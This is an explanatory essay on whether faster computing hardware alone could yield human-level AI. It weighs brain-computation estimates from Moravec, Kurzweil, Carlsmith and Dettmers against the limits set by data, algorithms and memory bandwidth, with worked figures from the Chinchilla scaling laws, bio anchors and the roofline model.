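# Whether more computing hardware is enough for human-level AI, or whether bandwidth, data and algorithms set the limit

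## What the question asks and the quantities it turns on

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means, loosely, a computer system that can do what people do with their minds. One old way to forecast its arrival relies mainly on hardware: estimate how fast the brain computes, then expect human-level AI at about the time computers reach that speed. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of this kind. The usual objection is that fast arithmetic is of little use if data reaches the processors too slowly, if there is too little data to learn from, or if the learning algorithm wastes computation and data.

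In a short blog post from around 2008, *Sufficient Computation*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford gave both the case that hardware was nearly sufficient for human-level AI and the objections to it. From a rough count of the brain's synapses, he estimated that IBM's BlueGene/L supercomputer had about a tenth of the brain's computing power, so he took the hardware to be within reach. He then listed criticisms of this estimate. A faithful simulation might need a hundred times more detail. On the other hand, AI may not need to simulate a brain at all, and the internet, treated as a single cluster of roughly a billion processors, already had more than enough operations per second. His last criticism was that a machine also needs enough bandwidth and low enough latency, the delay before a message between two parts of the machine arrives. Even with all of that, he wrote, "we are missing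 a vital ingredient: knowing how to do things."

Langford did not define the missing knowledge, and the first people to comment on the post questioned that phrase. His neighbouring post, *Turing's Club for Machine Learning*, gives one example of what it could include. Suppose a computer can run ten billion steps. A learning method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of examples can handle ten billion examples. If the time grows with the square of the number, the limit is 100,000, and a machine four times as fast only doubles it. Langford thought any effective AI must cope with very large amounts of experience, which rules out many methods however fast the chips are.

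### Two claims about hardware

"Hardware is enough" can mean two things. The direct hardware claim is that enough throughput (the arithmetic a machine can do per second), used with known methods, yields human-level AI. Langford denies this in his closing line. The indirect hardware claim is that growing throughput yields human-level AI because it lets people find the algorithms and produce the data. Langford's closing line doesn't rule this out, since people can sometimes gain the knowledge they lack through experiments.

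Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives the reason to take the second claim seriously. He distinguishes the hardware that runs an AI system from the hardware and data used to train it. Training, he says, uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand. So part of "knowing how to do things" comes from computing, although someone still has to devise the training method.

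Different evidence counts against each claim. If laboratories had computers faster than the brain for ten years and still produced no human-level AI, that would be strong evidence against the direct claim, but a defender of the indirect claim could reply that the experiments were still under way. A critic of the indirect claim would have to show that extra experiments no longer turn up better methods, or that computers cannot help produce the data that matters.

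### Training, running and moving data

The unit of computing work here is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Throughput is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Most of the good numbers are for language models, which learn to predict text. A language model reads text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and gives each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

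Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the text. A loss of 1.95 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. During training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N FLOP per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By this formula, its training took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s could run the finished model at about 7,000 tokens a second,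 but would have needed more than 18 years to train it. One of Langford's readers remarked that an AI ten or a hundred times slower than a person would still be an amazing achievement. That is fair for running a system, but a hundredfold slowdown in training can make a project impractical.

"Bandwidth" also has two meanings here. Machine bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and processors, or between processors. Langford's criticism was about machine bandwidth and latency. The sensory input rate is the number of bits or bytes per second that reach a learner from the world, for example through a child's eyes and ears. The two are easy to confuse because they are measured in the same units.

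Chinchilla shows how much the size of a training dataset can differ from the amount of data moved during training. Its text collection takes up about 10 terabytes on disk. Training processed this text in batches of 1.5 to 3 million tokens, and each batch required reading all 70 billion parameters at least once, which is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over the whole run, at least 65,000 terabytes moved inside the machine, not counting intermediate results. Faster memory would have shortened the run, but the model would still have had the same text to learn from.

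### Necessary, scarce and binding

Throughput, machine bandwidth, data and algorithms are all necessary in some amount, but progress depends on which one is the binding constraint. Increasing that input would improve the result now, while increasing the others would do little.

Development economists use the idea in much the same way. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked which of a poor country's many economic distortions a government should tackle first. They advised reformers to start with the one where a slight reduction would bring the largest direct gain, which may not be the biggest distortion. In their example, very high taxes on international borrowing might hardly matter in a country where few people want to invest, because cheaper foreign money would go unused.

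By the same reasoning, an input can be necessary or scarce without being the binding constraint. A laboratory needs electricity to train a model, but if it already has power to spare, it gains nothing from a second power line. An input can also be expensive and slow to obtain, yet do little good when more of it arrives. So Langford is right that bandwidth must suffice, but this does not establish that bandwidth is what limits AI. The binding constraint can also change over time, since relieving one constraint usually exposes another.

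How tightly a constraint binds depends on whether the inputs can replace one another. At one extreme they cannot, and must increase together, just as a crop short of nitrogen does not respond to extra potassium. Throughput and machine bandwidth come close to this. As Carlsmith notes, processors sit idle when too little data reaches them, and moving data faster is less useful when there are too few processors to work on it. At the other extreme, more of one input makes up for less of another, so no single input is the limit, and the best one to increase is whichever costs least to increase. Parameters and training data lie somewhere in between, and a formula describes how far one can replace the other.

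### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this one to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can foresee every word of a text. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

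For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, the parameter term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.18, for a total loss of about 1.95. Unlimited parameters would remove the first term, and unlimited data would remove the second. In this range, more of one input can make up for less of the other. By the same constants, a model half the size reaches the same loss with about 1.6 trillion tokens. But with only 1 trillion tokens, no model of any size gets below 1.87.

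Data therefore seems to be the tighter constraint, but the wide margin is doubtful. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph, fitted the same formula again and got a clearly different result. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the results differed because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The comparison below applies both sets of constants to the same example.

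| Fall in loss at 70 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Unlimited data | 0.179 | 0.085 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Twice the data | 0.032 | 0.019 |

With the corrected constants, the gap nearly disappears. The lower two rows are also closer to what "binding" means, because nobody can buy unlimited data, and doubling either input requires the same extra compute.

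If the compute budget, 6ND, is fixed, one per cent more parameters means about one per cent less data. The best split is where the effects of these two changes on the loss cancel out, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the split by three methods and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, which came to about 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted constants give about 20, in agreement with the other two methods. At that split, training compute is the limit, rather than parameters or data alone, as long as there is fresh text to train on.

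Earlier practice was far from this. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Laboratories built ever larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. One of these, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and roughly one training token per parameter. Under both sets of constants, unlimited data would have cut Gopher's loss by two and a half to five times as much as unlimited parameters would have. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, over four times its tokens and about the same training compute, and it did better on nearly every test that Hoffmann and colleagues ran.

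The amount of compute was the same, so that improvement came from knowing how to use it. But that knowledge came from more than 400 training runs, which fits what the indirect hardware claim predicts.

The 20-to-1 ratio looks fairly robust. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever reading they used. However, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and developers often train small models on far more data because small models are cheap to run. Diffusion language models use a different training method, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more data for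 them than Chinchilla's rule.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated to larger training runs. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the error to the plus sign between the law's last two terms, which makes the benefit of extra data the same for a small model as for a large one. Across several hundred runs, raising parameters and data together reduced loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. Parameters and data therefore need to rise together more than the law implies, although the error reaches several per cent only when one is far out of proportion to the other. The law also assumes that no training text is repeated; *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits a version for repeated text.

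### Low loss and human-level ability

These formulas predict loss, not human-level AI, and language models have had lower loss than people for some time. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people and models on ordinary web text and found that people did consistently worse than even small models, including one with 1.3 billion parameters. Nobody would have said that model matched people at much else. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that a model can predict tokens better than people and still plan poorly, and that its advantage may come partly from how much general knowledge it stores.

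"Human-level" has two common meanings. The weaker one is matching people on a chosen set of tasks, and whether a model does so depends on which people it is compared with. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues report scores of 34.5 per cent for the average human rater, 43.9 for GPT-3 (a model from 2020), 67.6 for Chinchilla and 89.8 for human experts. The hardware, text and methods of 2020 were therefore enough to beat the average rater on this test, but Chinchilla was still 22 points short of the experts.

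The stronger meaning is outperforming professionals in nearly all occupations that are not mainly physical. Carlsmith uses a similarly broad standard, the ability to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can.

The choice of tasks used to define human-level AI affects which constraint is likely to set the limit. Exam subjects have many textbooks and past papers, so a system that falls short there may need only more compute to learn from them. But much of what a good lawyer or engineer does over a month is never written down, and more processors would not give a laboratory a record of it. People who disagree about whether hardware is enough may simply have different jobs in mind.

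## Whether computers as fast as the brain are enough

The hardware forecast has three premises:

1. The human brain does about X operations per second.
2. Computers will reach X, at an affordable price, by a date that a forecaster can estimate from past trends.
3. A computer that does X operations per second can do what a human brain does.

Human-level AI should then follow soon after that date. People have argued for fifty years about the value of X, but the third premise is the weak one. It is plausible if it means only that some program, known or unknown, would make such a computer as capable as a person. But the forecast also requires someone to have that program.

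### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. He put the retina at about a million edge and motion detections per image, at ten images a second. A robot vision program needs around 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina by volume, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. He expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

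The value of X has only a modest effect on the date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his figure for the brain rose from 10^12 in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. The last increase did not change his predicted date of about 2030, because the price of computing had meanwhile begun to fall faster. If that price halves every year, a tenfold error in X moves the date by a little over three years.

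Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he said around 2020. He also expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell its typed conversation from a person's.

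The second premise has done fairly well. In 2020 a V100, a chip widely used for AI, did about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. That is Moravec's figure for the brain at ten times his target price, ten years before his deadline. Kurzweil's price was too optimistic, since $1,000 bought about a thousandth of what he had predicted for 2020. But the largest supercomputer of that year, Fugaku, did 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, forty times his figure for the brain. (Instructions, calculations and FLOP are different units, so these comparisons are rough.)

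Neither man thought that hardware would be enough by itself. Moravec argued from history for putting it first. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI researchers could not afford the big machines and kept working at about a million instructions per second. After 1990 their computers doubled in power every year, and programs that read text, recognised speech and drove cars across the country soon followed. As early as 1974 he had thought of a growing computer as a platform for evolving the algorithms, which is the indirect hardware claim. He also allowed time for the software. In *Rise of the Robots* he put the arrival of robots that rival human intelligence at 2050, some twenty years after the hardware.

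The economist Robin Hanson doubted this reading of the history in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because computing speed seemed to be the limit in those fields. They worked instead on problems where the limit seemed to be how much knowledge a program had, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster processors to bring progress on those. He asked why, if Moravec was right, we shouldn't fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

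Moravec answered with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when the workstations have become a million times faster. If all but ten are fired and each of the ten gets a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He thus conceded that the number of people trying things matters too, though he still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how discoveries depend on both researchers and machines, but neither of them had one.

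Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and, in Edge's *The Singularity*, described the software as the more controversial part. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and argued that it would arrive in time because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs this argument and finds that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or against hardware progress, so he had no basis for saying that the two would arrive together. Developers made today's language models by training them on text, with little help from brain scans.

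John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, had disagreed from the start. He thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), on an early paper by Moravec, he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. AI computers then did about a million operations per second, so a billion times more is 10^15 operations per second, or roughly ten V100s. McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of his time looks right, since laboratories have had that much power for years and their best systems use learning methods quite unlike the reasoning programs of 1976.

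McCarthy's bolder claim, that the computers of 1976 would suffice with good enough programs, is harder to judge. Chinchilla would need about a day and a half to produce one token on such a machine. But a much better program might be nothing like Chinchilla, and McCarthy acknowledged that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

### How fast is the brain?

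Langford's estimate in *Sufficient Computation* is the simplest. He multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10^2 operations per second each, which gives 10^17 bit operations per second for the brain. An ordinary computer of the time ran 10^9 cycles per second on about 10^2 bits per cycle, a millionth as many. He put BlueGene/L at a tenth of the brain's rate by converting its recorded peak of 0.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s to about 10^16 bit operations per second.

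One of his readers objected that neurons fire, not synapses, and that 10^12 neurons firing a hundred times a second make only 10^14 operations a second. But each firing reaches thousands of synapses of different strengths, and a computer has to do some work for each of them. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand because the two men counted different things as an operation.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, assuming that the right software exists and that memory and bandwidth are adequate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. His main approach, the mechanistic method, estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to keep its abilities. If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a signal reaches each one 0.1 to 1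 times a second on average, there are 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. If each event takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Langford's estimate is at the top of this range, but it assumes a firing rate at least a hundred times higher and only one bit operation per event.

The functional method estimates the brain's computing power by measuring how much computing existing programs use to do roughly the same job as one part of the brain, then scaling up. Moravec's retina argument is an example. Carlsmith also applied the method to the visual cortex, using image-recognition networks for comparison, but gave it less weight because image recognition may be only part of what the visual cortex does, and the rest of the brain may work differently. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who commented on Moravec's paper, had made a similar objection about the retina, which is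 thin, flat and highly specialised. His own estimate, based on signals between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10^16 per second.

The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to cap the computation needed to match it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per bit erased, a computer would need at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive, but he thought a higher requirement was unlikely. He left a fourth method, based on communication inside the brain, largely unexamined.

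He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10^21. His central range alone spans a factor of ten thousand. He repeatedly said that the right software "may be very hard to create". He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus.

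Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated the brain's computation at about 10^21 FLOP/s, far above that range. He argued that a neuron does much more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, can produce their own spikes, so he modelled a single neuron as a small neural network and counted the computation needed to filter its inputs across space and over five time steps. He called the result a lower bound because it left out signalling by proteins and genes inside the cell. On this estimate, a supercomputer would match the brain in 2037 at the earliest, though he thought a date after 2080 was more realistic.

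Dettmers, though, estimated the computation needed to imitate neurons, whereas Carlsmith estimated what is needed to do the brain's tasks. Dettmers says the cerebellum does almost all of the computation he counted, while the cerebrum carries out almost all of the important functions. His total also puts the brain very close to the physical limit on energy efficiency, within a factor of seven if each operation erases even one bit. So 10^21 is probably too high an estimate of what AI needs, although no experiment rules it out.

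### A lifetime of computation

A computer as fast as the brain still needs a trained system to run, and speeding up a poor system does not make it good. The computer scientist Ernest Davis illustrated this with a thought experiment, quoted in *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022), about a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejects relativity, atomic theory and Darwinian evolution. If he were made a thousand times faster, he would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers.

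Training changes the system and, as with Chinchilla, takes far more computation than running it. Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998, when he expected computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than those inside robots, to do the learning once and copy the result into every robot.

The brain's closest equivalent to training compute is the computation it does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP by age thirty. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, released in 2025. These totals are about 20 and 500 times the brain's, yet neither model could take over most professional jobs.

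How far they overshot depends on the estimate of the brain's speed:

| Brain's speed, FLOP/s | Thirty years, FLOP | GPT-4, in lifetimes | Grok 4, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of the mechanistic range) | 10^22 | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 (top of the mechanistic range) | 10^26 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10^21 (Dettmers) | 10^30 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

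Across Carlsmith's whole range of estimates, Grok 4 was trained with at least as much computation as a person's brain performs in a lifetime. If Dettmers is right, it had only a two-thousandth as much, so its falling short of human level would not count against the direct hardware claim. On the more likely figures, that claim fails in its most natural form, because a lifetime's worth of computation, used with the methods of 2023 to 2025, does not produce human-level AI.

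A better learning method might reach human level with 10^24 FLOP or much less, since people do, although they are born with whatever evolution has built in. The same methods might also work with more compute, because language models are much smaller than brains. Chinchilla has 7 × 10^10 parameters, while the brain has 10^14 or more synapses. When writing ten tokens a second, Chinchilla uses about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's range for the brain.

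A network with one parameter for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would need 2 × 10^15 training tokens, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training it would take about 10^30 FLOP, more than two thousand times the training compute of Grok 4. This assumes that enough tokens are available.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used his work in 2020 to forecast when developers could afford to *train* a human-level system. She compared the growth of available compute with several guesses at the amount needed, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP worked out above. The evolution anchor counts all the computation nervous systems did in the course of evolution up to humans. She assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time for roughly a billion years, each with a nervous system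 equivalent to about 10^4 FLOP/s, which comes to about 10^41 FLOP.

According to *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI*, the computation in a human lifetime is a lower bound on what human-level AI requires only if artificial learning methods are less efficient than human ones. The computation in evolution is an upper bound only if engineers can search at least as well as blind evolution did, and if evolution did not get lucky. Luck is hard to rule out because anyone who asks whether evolution got lucky lives on a planet where it produced intelligence, even if it fails on a million planets for every success.

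A gap of 17 orders of magnitude between floor and ceiling is too wide for a forecast, so Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how training needs grow with the size of a network. *Hans Moravec*, an entry in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her rough figures as 10^16 FLOP/s to run the system and 10^33 FLOP, or a billion lifetimes of computation, to train it. Her central date for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was around 2050.

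Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He noted that the brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that human-level AI must use 20 watts, or that it will arrive once computers can do a brain's worth of work on that much power. He saw no better reason to assume that AI must match the brain's operations per second. A different method of thinking will use a different amount of computation, perhaps many millions of times more or less. Yudkowsky also wrote an imaginary speech in which Moravec confidently predicts strong AI around 2010 and says that even two tenfold errors would shift the date by only about seven years. The calculation is sound, but the conclusion was wrong because the third premise was false.

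This objection seems right against any single figure taken from biology. It has less force against the evolution anchor as a ceiling, which rests only on the claim that one very crude search succeeded with about that much compute and a competent search should not need more. But a ceiling of 10^41 is some 200 trillion times the compute used to train Grok 4, so it does little to narrow the range of dates. The floor is even less useful in an argument about algorithms, since it holds only if nobody finds a method better than the brain's.

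In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judged that the premises of Cotra's forecast had held up impressively, but that its date was about twenty years later than forecasters now expect. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes his explanation that Cotra was close on spending and FLOP per dollar, but algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* gives her less credit. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much compute human-level AI needs, and that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised her model, replaced the biological anchors with his own figures. In 1998, too, hardware growth was easier to predict than the compute required.

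### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo (2021) had already proposed a way to argue about the requirement without any biology. In the scenario of *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, every computer becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and over the next five years researchers have the same ideas that they had in reality. DeepMind spends 10^35 FLOP on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, instead of about 10^23, and OpenAI scales up GPT-3 in the same way. Kokotajlo asks whether that would be enough for transformative AI. The budget equals a hundred billion lifetimes of human brain computation, roughly one for every person ever born. If the direct hardware claim fails even here, it fails for any computer that anyone is likely to build.

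Kokotajlo thought it would probably be enough, and sketched five things that people might make:

- OmegaStar, an enormously enlarged AlphaStar that learns from a huge library of video games and from language.
- Amp(GPT-7), a language model with 10^17 parameters and 10^17 pieces of training data, many copies of which then work together like the staff of a bureaucracy.
- Crystal Nights, an artificial evolution of creatures in a simulated world.
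- Skunkworks, an automated engineer that tries out vast numbers of designs in detailed physical simulations.
- Neuromorph, a simulated brain built from scans, with a search over all the details that neuroscientists don't know until it works.

One reviewer complained that the numbers were impressive but uninformative. Amp runs its model 100 million times on each task, and GPT-3's actual budget would already have been enough for a small version with 10,000 runs per task. Both numbers sound like plenty, but nobody knows which abilities either would produce. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant the systems as illustrations. His argument instead extrapolates from the steady gains that larger models had already shown, and he admitted that those gains might level off for some reason nobody yet understands.

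The thought experiment also speeds up computers without adding to the world's data. Training Amp's model would take 6 × 10^34 FLOP by the usual formula, which fits the budget. But it would also take 10^17 pieces of data, about 70,000 times the amount of text Chinchilla was trained on. Kokotajlo wanted to use all the world's video and audio as well. If that still isn't enough data, the extra processors would be of little use.

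This problem affects OmegaStar and Crystal Nights less, because a simulated world produces new experience as fast as the computer can run it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, from about five million games against itself. But the rules of Go determine who won, while an artificial evolution needs a score to decide which creatures survive. One of Langford's readers remarked that he had never seen a formula that scores the "degree of true intelligence", and that human judges are many orders of magnitude slower than a program. Artificial evolution would also have to be far more efficient than natural evolution, since a full rerun at Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take a million times the budget.

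Another critic said that even if a trillionfold increase in computing were enough for human-level AI, this would not show whether smaller increases would be, because Kokotajlo designed his examples for that one budget. Kokotajlo answered that someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 12 extra orders of magnitude must spread the other 90 per cent over smaller amounts, and would need a special reason to concentrate it all near 12. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the initial judgement that 12 orders of magnitude would probably be enough, which his reviewer found unsupported.

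Training compute has since grown by a little over 3 of the 12 orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 to about 1,600 times that for Grok 4. But developers also changed their methods and data over those years, so we can't tell from Grok 4 how far the ideas of 2020 would have gone with more computing power alone.

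## Bandwidth inside the machine

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching the brain assumes that memory and bandwidth keep up with the arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has a peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so one chip has enough arithmetic throughput. But when an H100 runs a large language model for a single user, it does well under one per cent of the arithmetic it could do, because it spends the rest of the time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory.

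A processor can multiply only numbers that have reached it, and it can hold very few at once. A large model's parameters take up many gigabytes and sit in separate memory chips beside the processor. To generate one token, the processor has to fetch every parameter, use it for one multiplication and one addition, and discard it to make room for others. It fetches them all again for the next token.

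### The roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program does for each byte it moves between memory and processor. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, combined it with the machine's peak throughput and memory bandwidth to get an upper limit on a program's speed:

speed limit = the smaller of (peak throughput) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph with intensity on the horizontal axis, the limit rises in a straight line until it reaches the peak, then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. Faster memory would help only programs under the slope, and a faster processor would help only those under the flat part.

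Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip's peak speed is 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so it can do about 600 FLOP per byte moved to or from memory. Any program that does less arithmetic per byte leaves part of the processor idle.

Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters just fit in an H100's memory at one byte each. Writing a token takes about 140 billion FLOP and requires reading 70 billion bytes, an intensity of 2 FLOP per byte. The reading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip writes about 48 tokens a second, although its processor could handle 14,000. It can't start on later tokens during the read, because each token depends on the one before.

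The remedy is to serve many people at once. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everybody's next token, so the intensity rises in proportion to the number of users:

| Users at once | FLOP per byte | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of peak throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 60 | 48 | 1,400 | 10% |
| 300 | 600 | 48 | 14,000 | 100% |
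| 3,000 | 6,000 | 5 | 14,000 | 100% |

Up to about 300 users, adding more barely slows anyone's text. Beyond that the processor is fully busy, and everyone's text slows down. Real services fall short of these figures because the chip must also reread each conversation's stored intermediate results for every new token, and users can't share these results. Long conversations therefore lower the intensity and fill up the memory.

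A brain serves only one person, so the relevant comparison is with a chip running a language model for a single user. An H100 doing this performs about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain. So a chip can match the brain in peak throughput and still be too slow to do the brain's work one step at a time, if that work needs as much data per operation as a language model does.

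### The memory wall

Processors have improved faster than the memory that supplies their data, and engineers call the resulting limit the memory wall. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's standard AI server rose eightfold between the V100 and H100 generations, but its memory bandwidth rose less than fourfold. A program therefore has to do about twice as much arithmetic on each byte it fetches from memory to use the newer server's full speed.

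The gap is wide in supercomputers too. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks China's LineShine first in the world, at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the HPL benchmark, which consists mostly of multiplying large matrices and so reuses each number many times. On HPCG, which Frontier Enterprise describes as closer to the data-heavy patterns of real applications, LineShine reached 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, one per cent of its HPL speed. Fugaku, the largest supercomputer of 2020, has about a fifth of LineShine's HPL speed but nearly three quarters of its HPCG speed.

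This affects the old hardware forecasts. Fugaku's HPL speed is forty times Kurzweil's figure for the brain, but its HPCG speed is only 1.6 times that figure. The HPL comparison is fairer if intelligence needs dense arithmetic rather than scattered lookups, but nobody knows which the brain relies on. Language models rely mainly on large matrix multiplications, partly because these suit the available chips.

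### Measuring the brain's communication

Each synapse in a brain stores the strength of its connection where the signal passes through, rather than in a separate memory. But signals still have to travel between neurons, and one way to compare this traffic with a computer's is to count traversed edges per second (TEPS).

The TEPS benchmark gives a computer an enormous random network of nodes joined by links, or edges. The computer starts at one node and visits all its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. This involves hardly any arithmetic, and the computer spends almost all its time looking up unpredictable places in memory or sending messages to other processors.

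AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates the brain's performance in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It treats neurons as nodes and synapses as edges, and counts an edge each time a signal crosses a synapse. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 signals a second, the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Sequoia, the best computer of 2014, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of that range.

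AI Impacts gave three reasons to suspect that communication is a bottleneck for the brain. The brain is a large computer, and as a computer grows, the number of connections it needs for fast communication grows faster than the number of processors. Communication also tends to be the bottleneck in similar computing tasks, such as running large neural networks. Finally, the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals, and much of its mass is the fibres that carry them. Natural selection would presumably have favoured using those resources elsewhere if communication were not worth them. This is decent evidence that the brain needs a lot of communication, but a machine that works differently may need less.

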